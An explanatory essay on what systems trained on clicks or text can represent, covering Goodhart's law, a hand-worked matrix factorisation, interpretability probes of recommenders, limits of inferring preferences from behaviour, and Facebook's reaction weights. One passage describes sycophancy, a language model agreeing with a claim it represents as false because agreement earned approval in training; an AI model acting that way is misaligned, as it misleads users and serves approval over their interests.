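# Proxy metrics and meaning: what systems trained on clicks or on text can represent

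## The argument and its terms

A recommender system is software that predicts how each user will respond to a set of items, such as posts, videos or news stories, and ranks the items by that prediction. Facebook, YouTube and X fill their feeds this way. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to act as an assistant. For both kinds of system, engineers choose a number, called the training objective, and a computer adjusts the system's internal settings over many examples to raise or lower that number.

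A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for something that can't be measured directly. A company may want contented users who come back for years, but it cannot measure that when its software has to pick the next post, so it uses a proxy. On social media the usual proxy is engagement. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and seconds of watching. He calls this reliance on immediate actions the great virtue of engagement, because every post in the feed produces feedback at once.

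People disagree about what a system trained on clicks or on text can represent. For example, can software trained only on clicks represent whether a story is true, or whether a reader loved or hated it? A representation here is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses to produce its output.

### The argument from the click

A well-known negative answer comes from Cathy O'Neil, who runs the algorithm-auditing company ORCAA, in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020). AI cannot solve the problem of fake news, she says in the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft (2020), because Google has no way of sorting conspiracy from truth: "They don't have a proxy for truth that's better than a click." Written out as premises, the argument behind the remark is this:

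1. Training adjusts the system to raise a number.
2. The number records what people did and leaves out why they did it.
3. So nothing in training distinguishes a true story from a false one that draws the same clicks, or love from anger.
4. So the system cannot represent truth, love or anger.

O'Neil's sentence about the click covers the first three lines. She leans towards the fourth when she complains that people talk about AI "as if it will know truth".

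O'Neil gave a fuller account to a United States Senate committee the following year, in her *Testimony for “Social Media Platforms and the Amplification of Domestic Extremism”* (2021). She explained that an algorithm needs past data and a definition of success. Two people with the same closet and the same memories can choose very different clothes if one dresses for comfort and the other to look professional. By her account, the data for Facebook's feed are everything the user has ever done on Facebook, and success means keeping the user there as long as possible. Each user and each post gets a long list of scores, one per topic, and the software matches the lists. Her own scores are high for crafts and baseball and low for football. Engineers call such a list an embedding. Its numbers are learned in training and together stand for a user, an item or a word. O'Neil simplifies by giving every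 number a topic. In many real systems nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they track.

The scores change with users' behaviour, and this is the part of her testimony closest to the second premise. Sharing a post and writing a comment condemning it both count as engagement, and both cause the software to show the post more.

The same testimony complicates the line from the film. Platforms run separate filter algorithms, which learn from posts already labelled as prohibited. These labels are judgements about content, so the companies have a signal other than the click. O'Neil considers it a weak one. She told the senators that Facebook's own research showed its tools catching 2 to 5 per cent of prohibited content, and that familiar messages get past them when reworded. Her claim about proxies is therefore easier to defend as a judgement of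 the signals available in 2021 than as a claim that no better signal could exist.

### When a proxy stops working

Goodhart's law is the general form of the worry about clicks. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats Marilyn Strathern's later version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. At a hypothetical newspaper, each hour of reporting adds one point to a story's worth and brings in 1,000 clicks. Each hour spent on the headline brings in 3,000 clicks but adds no worth. At first every reporter spends one hour on the headline. A story with four hours of reporting gets 7,000 clicks and one with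 nine hours gets 12,000, so an editor who sorts by clicks also sorts by worth. Then the editor starts paying by the click. A reporter with ten hours now spends them all on the headline, and the story gets 30,000 clicks but has no worth.

Some loss occurs even when nobody reacts to the metric. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest scores partly selects for luck. If worth and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread, a story 10 points above average on the metric is, on average, only 5 points above average in worth. The editor still gains by choosing it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy and finds that, as selection on the proxy grows without limit, the goal may keep rising to its maximum, stall below it, or sink to its minimum. *Take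 Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that the outcome depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the discrepancy. Even *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper about catastrophic risk, acknowledges that not every proxy becomes harmful.

The argument so far concerns the gap between a metric and the goal it stands for, and leaves open what a system trained on the metric represents. Software rewarded for clicks in training could in principle track the worth of every story perfectly and still rank a worthless one first. *Take Goodhart Seriously* also distinguishes a second gap, between the training objective and what the trained system achieves. The system does not fully achieve that objective, so even "it maximises clicks" is an idealisation.

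### Two readers, one headline

Suppose two readers each click once on a local paper's headline, "New water plant is safe, city says". Ines trusts the paper and wants to know whether she can stop buying bottled water. Paul is sure the city is lying and wants to find a sentence to attack in the comments.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for an action consists of the desire and belief the person acts on. He called this pair the "primary reason" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). He also held, against followers of Wittgenstein, that such reasons cause actions. The log records the act that Ines and Paul both performed, but not their different reasons for it.

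Training here rewards the click, so both readers count equally. An objective that also counted comments would make Paul count for more than Ines. Facebook's objective has that form, since it is a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

A separate question is whether the system represents these reasons, meaning that some internal state differs between Ines and Paul in a way that corresponds to trust and fury. It could hardly do so after one click. But if reasons are causes, they also have other effects. Ines reads to the end and closes the page. Paul reaches the comments in ten seconds, writes three, and the next morning clicks on a story about the mayor's expenses. Software that has to predict the next click will do better if its embedding for Paul differs from its embedding for Ines. We would have to test whether that difference amounts to anything like fury, or only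 to "comments a lot on city politics".

What a system represents is a separate question from how it uses the representation. If the software does separate angry readers from trusting ones, a ranking built to collect clicks can use the difference to find Paul more things to be angry about, while a ranking built for another purpose could use it to avoid angering him. Language models have a version of this problem in sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. A model might represent a claim as false and agree with it anyway because agreement earned approval in training.

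The final question is who or what has feelings. Ines and Paul do, but the answers so far do not settle whether the software does. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found internal patterns for emotions that change a model's behaviour, but they note in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* that this does not show whether the model has any feelings.

Revealed preference is what an observer infers that a person wants from what the person does, and stated preference is what the person says when asked. Paul's clicks reveal an appetite for scandal at city hall, but if asked, he may say he wants less of it. According to Narayanan's account for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Netflix originally recommended films that a user was likely to rate highly out of five, and such a rating is a stated preference. Ratings may well be a better proxy than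 clicks, but they don't record the viewer's reason, so one star from a viewer who was bored looks the same as one star from a viewer who dislikes the director's politics.

### The counter-argument

The reply starts from language models, and it has premises of its own:

1. People write what they write because of what they believe, want and feel.
2. So a good prediction of the next words often depends on what the writer, or a character in the text, believes, wants and feels.
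3. So training a system to predict text favours internal states that track those beliefs, desires and feelings.
4. So mastering the rules of language is a step toward understanding motives.

As Anthropic puts it, an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a program that has to continue the message needs some grasp of the difference. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the longer example of a story that a version of Claude continued before any training as an assistant. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to produce that continuation, the model has to represent what Linda and David each believe, intend and want.

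Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the boldest version of the claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. He said that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) well means understanding the reality that produced it. People have thoughts, feelings and ideas, he argued, and "all of those could be deduced from next-token prediction". The claim depends heavily on how well the system predicts. A perfect predictor might need to understand all of this, while a real network may get most of its predictions right through shortcuts that have nothing to do with anyone's mind.

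*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes a more limited claim. It argues that language models *sometimes* infer approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence the text the model produces. Andreas acknowledges the opposing case, that these models see only text and have no direct evidence of the mental states behind it. He also shows failures. In one, a version of GPT-3 wrote as a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then said a sentence later that she always made it for them in childhood. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but the example shows that a model can produce fluent grammar well before it can represent a coherent author.

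The last line of the reply is the weakest, because understanding may require more than a useful internal state. John Searle challenges that line with his Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols he cannot read. People who argue that understanding requires grounding, a connection between symbols and the things they are about, challenge it too.

### The step in dispute

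Both sides can agree that training rewards only the metric, and that the data record what people did but not why. They disagree about whether what training rewards determines what the system represents. According to the argument from the click, it does, so a system whose training data has no label for anger has no representation of anger. This is false as a general rule, and a toy experiment by Andreas shows why.

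Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who writes only what he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long and without an author label, and trained a small network to predict the text. He then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, to test whether that activity contained information about the author. From the activity at the fifth token of an article, the probe identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy on articles it had not seen, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. The network learned to represent the author's type, without being rewarded for identifying authors, because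 this information made the next proposition easier to predict.

A probe can turn up information that the network never uses, so researchers also test whether changing the network's internal activity changes its behaviour. In steering, they do this by adding a chosen direction to that activity. Andreas did something similar when he set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, and it produced type A propositions 89 per cent of the time. He also reports a similar result from real text by Alec Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network on the words of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in that network predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a rating was positive or negative, and forcing the unit high or low made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

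So a system can represent something that its training never named. The network in the toy experiment tracks which author believes what, but nothing in its training favours A's propositions over B's where the two conflict, so nothing pushes it to represent which are correct. The original argument therefore still holds for truth here, though it fails for belief. Belief is easy to represent in this experiment because the authors write exactly what they think. The probe could not distinguish someone who wrote type A articles sincerely from someone who wrote them for money.

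The experiments suggest that a system trained on clicks can represent a hidden reason only if the reason leaves some trace in the record and the trace helps with prediction. Irritation can show anywhere in the few hundred words of a product review, while a click is recorded as a yes or a no, with a time, an item, and the same person's earlier and later clicks. If Ines and Paul behaved alike in everything that the platform logs, no amount of training on the log could tell them apart.

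## What a model trained only on clicks learns

Matrix factorisation is a standard method for recommending items using only a record of who clicked on what. Its input is a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and clicks in the cells, with no headlines, pictures or story text. A version small enough to calculate by hand shows what the method can and can't learn about readers like Ines and Paul.

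### Matrix factorisation by hand

Suppose a local paper has shown four articles to four readers. Two of the articles are opinion columns by a writer who campaigns for bicycle lanes, and two are about gardening. A 1 means the reader clicked on the article, and a −1 means the reader saw it but didn't click.

| Reader | Bicycle column 1 | Bicycle column 2 | Roses | Compost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
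| Bo | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cleo | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The method gives every reader and every article an embedding of the same length. To predict whether a reader will click on an article, the program takes the dot product of their embeddings, which means it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. One number each is enough for this table, so the prediction is the reader's number times the article's.

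Training looks for the embeddings that make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = sum over the table of (actual − predicted)² + λ × (sum of the squares of all the embedding numbers)

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second part, called the regularisation term or L2 penalty, penalises large numbers, which stops the program from giving someone an extreme embedding based on two or three clicks. The constant λ, set to 1 here, controls how strong this second penalty is.

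One common way to find the minimum is to fix the articles' numbers and solve for the readers', then fix the readers' and solve for the articles', and repeat. Suppose the four articles start with the random numbers 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3. The best number is then 0.46 for Ana and Bo, and −0.46 for Cleo and Dev. With those fixed, the best number is 1.00 for both columns and −1.00 for both gardening articles. After more rounds the numbers settle at 0.87 for Ana, Bo and the columns, and −0.87 for Cleo, Dev and the gardening articles. The program now predicts 0.75 wherever there was a click and −0.75 wherever there wasn't. The loss is 7, of which 1 comes from the errors and 6 from the penalty. Embeddings of exactly 1 and −1 would predict perfectly, but the penalty would bring their loss to 8.

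Two of the articles were about bicycles and two about gardening, but the program had no information about their topics. The taste dimension appeared because people who clicked one article on a topic also clicked the other. Its sign is arbitrary, since a different random start could have given the gardeners the positive numbers. In longer embeddings, more than the sign is arbitrary. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every dot product and the penalty unchanged, so a taste will usually correspond to a direction that combines many of the numbers rather than to a single number.

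Real tables are very large and almost empty. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) used fashion purchases and ratings on Amazon, with about 1.09 million users and 182,000 products, and represented each user and product with 20 numbers. Fewer than one cell in ten thousand was filled. An empty cell could mean that the user disliked the product or never came across it, so the program treated a sample of empty cells as refusals. It also used a loss suited to probabilities instead of squared errors, but kept the dot product and the L2 penalty from the small table.

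### A fan and a critic

Two more readers join. A fan of the columnist clicks both columns because she agrees with them, and a critic clicks both because the columnist makes him furious. Neither opens the gardening articles, so their rows are identical.

With the articles' embeddings fixed, the loss for one new reader depends only on that reader's number, u. It is 4(1 − 0.87u)² + u², which graphs as a bowl with a single lowest point at u = 0.87. The fan and the critic both get 0.87, because the only information about a reader in the formula is the row of clicks. The same holds for embeddings of any length, since the penalty makes the bowl curve upwards in every direction. It also holds when the program trains readers and articles together, because at a minimum of the whole loss, each reader's embedding must also be the best one for that reader's row.

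Without the penalty, the loss can be lowest at many points, so two readers with the same clicks may get different vectors. Sampling empty cells at random can also make their vectors differ slightly, but neither difference would be related to anger.

Now the newspaper publishes a rebuttal of the columnist and shows it to both readers. Suppose each embedding has a second number, which is 0 for the older articles, and other people's clicks have already placed the rebuttal at (0, 1). The critic clicks on the rebuttal, but the fan does not. Solving again gives the two readers different embeddings, (0.87, 0.5) for the critic and (0.87, −0.5) for the fan.

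The program now predicts 0.5 for the critic and −0.5 for the fan for the next rebuttal, and 0.75 for both for the next bicycle column. A feed that ranks by predicted clicks would therefore still put the columnist at the top of the critic's page, above the articles that agree with the critic.

The second number shouldn't be called anger. A fan who opens rebuttals out of curiosity would have the same numbers as the critic, and a critic who doesn't bother to open rebuttals would have numbers close to the fan's. Such a model can encode a motive only to the extent that the motive changes the recorded behaviour. Recording more behaviour, such as an angry reply on X or the minutes watched on YouTube, adds information but doesn't remove this limit.

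*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) starts from the observation that a click is weak evidence of how much a user values an item, and builds a mathematical model of the consequences. In the model, a platform offers two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Users get a moderate benefit from popular items on average. A small fraction of users love niche items, and the rest dislike them. If that fraction is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by offering only popular items forever, so it never learns which users love niche items.

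Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by offering one popular and one niche item, then drops the niche item for users whose choices suggest they don't want it. For a platform that values each visit at 99 per cent of the one before, the second policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises the value users get by 53.4 per cent. The users are invented, so we can infer little about any real platform from these percentages. But on any platform, a difference between two people can stay out of the record because the ranking never shows them items they would respond to differently.

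### Concepts found in real recommenders

Anyone can spot the taste dimension by eye in a table of four articles, but not in millions of records, so researchers have borrowed tools from the study of image classifiers and language models.

*Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) is about descriptions such as "violent" or "funny", which no official catalogue settles and on which viewers may disagree. The researchers trained a matrix factorisation, with 50 numbers per embedding, on 20 million star ratings of 27,000 films by 138,000 users, from a public data set from the film site MovieLens. The users had also typed in 465,000 tags, which the researchers kept for later. A star rating records whether the viewer liked the film, which a click doesn't, so this study is only indirect evidence about clicks.

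They used a concept activation vector to find a tag in the embeddings. For "violent", the positive examples are the embeddings of films that a user tagged as violent, and the negative examples are those of films that the same user tagged with other words. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups, and the numbers it learns form a direction in the embedding space. A film scores higher for violence the further it lies along that direction. Andreas used the same kind of probe on his toy encyclopedia.

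Göpfert and colleagues tested each direction on pairs of films, one that a user had given the tag and one that the same user hadn't, and counted how often it ranked the tagged film higher. Across 164 common tags, the better methods got about 80 per cent of these pairs right, where guessing would get 50. One of those methods scored 91 per cent for "sci-fi" but only 78 for "funny". People mean different things by "funny". To test how much this matters, the researchers merged the tags for parody, satire and dark humour into one artificial tag, which each user applied in only one sense. A single direction for all users ranked 71 per cent of pairs correctly. When the algorithm could sort users into groups and learn a direction for each group, it ranked 87 per cent correctly.

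Concept activation vectors require someone to think of a concept first and supply examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no examples. It is a small network that rewrites each embedding as another list, usually a longer one, in which most entries are zero or close to it, and then rebuilds the original embedding from that list. Its loss penalises both poor rebuilding and activity in the list. As a result, each entry, called a neuron, tends to specialise in one recurring pattern. Researchers then name each neuron by looking at the items that activate it most.

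Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, trained such autoencoders on film and music recommenders. For films, they used a smaller MovieLens set of a million ratings and counted every rated film as a positive example, whether the user had given it one star or five. As with the fan and the critic, the recommender's training data therefore didn't distinguish loving a film from hating it.

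The neurons were nonetheless easy to recognise. All fifty of the films that most activated the "Horror" neuron in the matrix factorisation had the horror label in the MovieLens catalogue, though the autoencoder had never seen these labels. Horror is a small genre, so this is very unlikely to be luck. The "Sci-Fi" and "Comedy" neurons also reached 100 per cent, while "Action" reached 60 and "Crime" 52. Some neurons picked out a period, such as action films of the 1990s or films made before 1970, and one responded to popular films. None of the concepts listed was an opinion of a film.

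Another study also had poor results with opinions. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) worked with recommenders that compress a user's whole history into an embedding and rebuild it. To study what the neurons stood for, they used autoencoders with 8,192 neurons, of which at most 16 could be active at a time. They used viewers' tags only afterwards, to label the neurons. Tags such as "Quentin Tarantino", "James Bond" and "Coen brothers" produced the most distinctive patterns of activity. In two of the three systems they analysed, the least distinctive tag was "boring", which they attributed to the vagueness of the word. I suspect that their choice of data also contributed, because they had discarded all ratings below four stars, which removed most of the evidence that viewers were bored.

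The closest thing to a motive in this literature comes from Amazon. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers who had answered a survey about their lives. They built embeddings from the categories in which each person shopped, trained a sparse autoencoder on them, and had a language model name the neurons. Then they used the named neurons to search for people who had recently become parents or moved house, and checked the results against the survey. The top of the list held 5.3 times as many people who had been through the event as a random draw would. In pairs of one person who had been through the event and one who hadn't, the ranking placed the person who had higher about 72 per cent of the time.

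The embeddings did carry information about a hidden cause, since having a baby leads to purchases but is not itself in the purchase record. This cause leaves an unusually clear trace because new parents buy things that hardly anyone else buys, while a columnist's fans and critics may not differ so clearly in what they click.

### Whose concepts are they?

The word "horror" comes from the person interpreting the model. Matrix factorisation would give a film the same embedding if its title were "item 2117". The model might contribute the grouping, by placing certain films close together because they attract the same people. A sceptic can reply that a clever enough method will find a grouping for any word you give it.

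Göpfert and colleagues tested that objection by inventing a tag for films released in an odd-numbered year, which presumably has no bearing on what anyone likes, and searching for it in the same way as the others. A single direction scored 51 to 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. Even the version that could split users into groups reached only 59 per cent, against 83 for horror. The search found directions that help to predict ratings but failed on the odd-year tag, which is strong evidence that the groupings were already in the embeddings.

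Results from sparse autoencoders depend more on the researcher's choices. Arviv and colleagues chose the number of neurons and tuned the training to make each neuron's top items as alike as possible. Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern of behaviour can always be split further or merged with another, so there is no fixed number of tastes to discover. They also discuss Korznikov and colleagues' finding that autoencoders used on language models can score as well with partly random, untrained components as when fully trained.

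To answer this criticism, they created data in which the true groupings were known. They defined 75 types of shopper, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", gave each of 100,000 artificial customers a mix of two to six types, and had a language model write the purchase histories. From the embeddings of a recommender trained on those histories, the autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 types. In a related test on simpler embeddings, the partly random version did as well only when the embeddings were very short. These results show that the method can find real groupings when they exist in the form it assumes. They didn't run the random comparison on their real data.

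The names given to neurons are the least reliable part of this work. Alfasi and colleagues had a language model label 50 neurons from the fashion recommender. It labeled one as women's clothing, but the products that activated that neuron were scattered widely across the embedding space, so the recommender didn't treat them as especially similar. One name in the Amazon study is "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster". That recommender had learned from the order in which people watched films, so the language model may well have added "low-quality" itself. A language model given only titles and categories would also have trouble naming a neuron for films that people watched in order to mock them, even if one existed.

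Researchers can test whether a grouping affects recommendations by changing a neuron and observing what the system recommends. When Arviv and colleagues increased one genre neuron in Bob Dylan's embedding, he rose into the top thirty recommendations for listeners of metal, pop and electronic music who had shown no interest in him. Spišák and colleagues boosted a "love story" neuron for a viewer who liked classic Hollywood, and the system recommended *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music* along with *Titanic*. In another of their systems, one way of choosing which neurons to boost failed completely. In the fashion study, scaling six neurons associated with women's clothing up or down by half moved the share of women's products only from 53 per cent to 54 or 52, in a sample of 50 users.

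On this evidence, the better-supported groupings belong to the model, and some of them control what it recommends. But interpreters can give them names that imply more than the groupings support. An interpreter could call the second number in the fan-and-critic example "hostility to the columnist", "willingness to hear the other side" or "interest in transport policy", and all three names fit the clicks. Philosophers have competing theories about what would make one of those names correct, but more clicks of the same kind wouldn't show which one is.

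### Why behaviour doesn't fix what a person wants

More data alone would not fix all of this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what the person wants without making assumptions about how rational the person is.

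The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. It models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants to take it. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

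Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, which is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Three ways of splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function are especially simple, and the critic's choice between clicking on a column and scrolling past it illustrates all three.

| Explanation | Reward for clicking | Reward for scrolling past | How the planner chooses | Result |
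|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Click |
| Anti-rational, with minus R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Click |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Clicks whatever the reward | Click |

In the first row, the critic wants to click. In the second, he wants not to click, but he reliably does the opposite of what he wants. In the third, he wants nothing. The same construction works for a lifetime of choices, so watching him for longer wouldn't show which row describes him.

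Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the facts, gives little reason to choose among the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward generates behaviour, so a pair that fits the observed behaviour can't be much simpler than that behaviour. All three explanations can be built from the behaviour with a few extra instructions, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

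A realistic account of a person lists what the person wants and, separately, the biases that get in the way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this account takes a longer program because it contains information that the behaviour alone doesn't, so Occam's razor would favour the absurd explanations over the sensible one. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in the sensible account also produces an opposite account that is almost exactly as simple. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account came out shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, which has no settled definition.

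Our confidence that the critic isn't anti-rational comes from what we assume about people, since his clicks would look the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

The theorem matters more when both explanations are believable. The critic may click because he enjoys a fight, or he may click on impulse when he would prefer a quiet evening. Both explanations predict the same next click, so the difference doesn't matter for a feed built to collect clicks. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts scientific theories that always make the same predictions, where either will do, with preferences that predict the same behaviour. A feed built to serve the critic's wishes should show him more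 of the columnist if he enjoys the fight and less if he doesn't.

Later work has mostly confirmed this difficulty and made it more precise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward as necessary for any method that infers reward from behaviour. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people usually pick the better option but make random mistakes, with fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under that assumption, the critic's steady clicking is good evidence that he wants the columns. If he has a systematic weakness for provocation, the assumption is false and leads to the wrong conclusion about what he wants.

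Knowing the weakness may not be enough either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) considered people who discount the future hyperbolically, as research suggests many of us do. Such people give extra weight to whatever is immediate and may abandon at night the plan they made in the morning. Skalse and Abate found that such a person's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward to identify the best course of action for them.

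*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who sees only a history of people's actions can't identify certain fixed biases in how they take in information. The paper also analyses people who choose repeatedly between options and reinterpret bad results as good ones when the results conflict with what they already believe. Such a person has some chance of getting stuck on a worse option for ever, which would look like loyalty in a recommender's click data. Whether an observer could detect this second kind of bias just by watching is an open question.

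*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states this limit most plainly, and it applies to the two readers here. Suppose the same row of clicks could come from a fan, who would be best served by more columns, or a critic, who would be best served by fewer. Any procedure that sees only the row has the same probability of answering "more" for both readers, and the same probability of answering "fewer" for both. Those two probabilities add up to at most 1, so for at least one of the readers the procedure is right no more than half the time. Adding more records of the same kind doesn't change the argument.

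The paper adds that learning what people prefer is still possible. It lists three things that can distinguish the two cases: a justified assumption that rules one of them out, an intervention, or a reliable statement from the person. Showing both readers a rebuttal was an intervention. Asking the critic how he feels about the columnist would provide such a statement if he answered honestly and the platform recorded his answer separately from the click.

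## Facebook's reaction buttons and the weights given to love and anger

In early 2016, Facebook added five buttons to the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The platform records which button a user presses, so it has more direct information about the user's reaction than a click log provides. A click log can't separate a fan from a critic who clicks on the same things. For about three years, though, Facebook's ranking formula gave love and anger the same number of points.

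### The points formula

In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's 2021 report for CNN Business, uses leaked internal documents to describe the company's response. Facebook built a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" in just over a month and launched it in January 2018. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, meaning one with about five or more different words, was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.3 for strangers.

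The company based these numbers partly on surveys that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report two motives for the change. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that he wanted to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Internal memos show that staff also worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

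The five-to-one ratio between reactions and likes was slightly older than the metric and dated from 2017. Leaving out comments, reshares and relationships, the score was:

score = likes + 5 × (loves + hahas + wows + sads + angers)

A post with 100 likes and 10 love reactions therefore got 100 + 5 × 10 = 150 points, as did a post with 100 likes and 10 angry reactions. The formula added the five kinds of reaction together before multiplying, so it ignored which one users had chosen, even though Facebook had already collected that information. Later versions restored the distinction with a small change to the formula.

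| Period | Points for love | Points for anger | 100 likes and 10 loves | 100 likes and 10 angers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 150 | 150 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 115 | 115 |
| From about October 2020 | 2 | 0 | 120 | 100 |

Facebook chose to give love and anger reactions the same weight. That choice doesn't show that a machine can't distinguish them, since even a spreadsheet can count them in separate columns.

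A feed also has to predict how users will respond to posts they haven't seen. If the software gives you a 10 per cent chance of pressing love on one post and a 10 per cent chance of pressing angry on another, each prediction adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. To rank the first post higher, engineers need different weights and separate predictions for the two buttons. Facebook apparently could make such predictions. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, an index of the leaked documents compiled by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues for Gizmodo, lists one titled "Using p(anger) to Reduce the Impact Angry Reactions Have on Ranking Levers" and describes it as an internal test. Engineers normally write p(anger) for a predicted probability of anger.

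### What the staff found

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the internal documents to the US Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that one employee asked whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts at the expense of agreeable ones. Another employee warned that the plan could open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently", according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

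In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* (2022) adds that "wow" and "haha" were also more frequent on toxic posts and misinformation. These findings compare groups of posts, so they don't show what proportion of the posts that drew angry reactions were false.

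Also in 2019, staff proposed reducing the value of the reactions, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment. One employee wrote that caution had prevailed "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types and hence different emotions". This is the clearest evidence in the documents that the equal weights were deliberate, because the employee knew that the buttons stood for different emotions and described a decision to ignore that difference in the ranking.

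Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cites a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on harmful content, as saying that many of the leaked documents are posts and comment threads from the company's internal network. Anyone could comment, including people with no part in the decision, and the redactions hide the writers' names and job titles. The devil's-advocate question about controversial posts may well be that kind of comment. The data scientists' findings and the tables of weights are stronger evidence because they record work the company did.

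Some of the reported effects came from publishers and politicians who adapted to the metric. Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal report from April 2019 in which a Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". The party was explaining its own conduct, and blaming Facebook was convenient, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

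The angry button can't explain all of this, because comments also raised a post's score, whether they praised the post or condemned it. Before the adjustment for relationships, a significant comment was worth six angry faces. The chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his own site's posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all the comments had counted as significant and come from strangers, they would have added 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points to the post's score.

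Facebook's filters for harmful posts could also have too little effect on the ranking. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* explains that the company cut the score of a post it considered harmful by 50 to 90 per cent. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion. If the system classified one of these as harmful and halved its score, the post still had enough points to reach the top of the feed.

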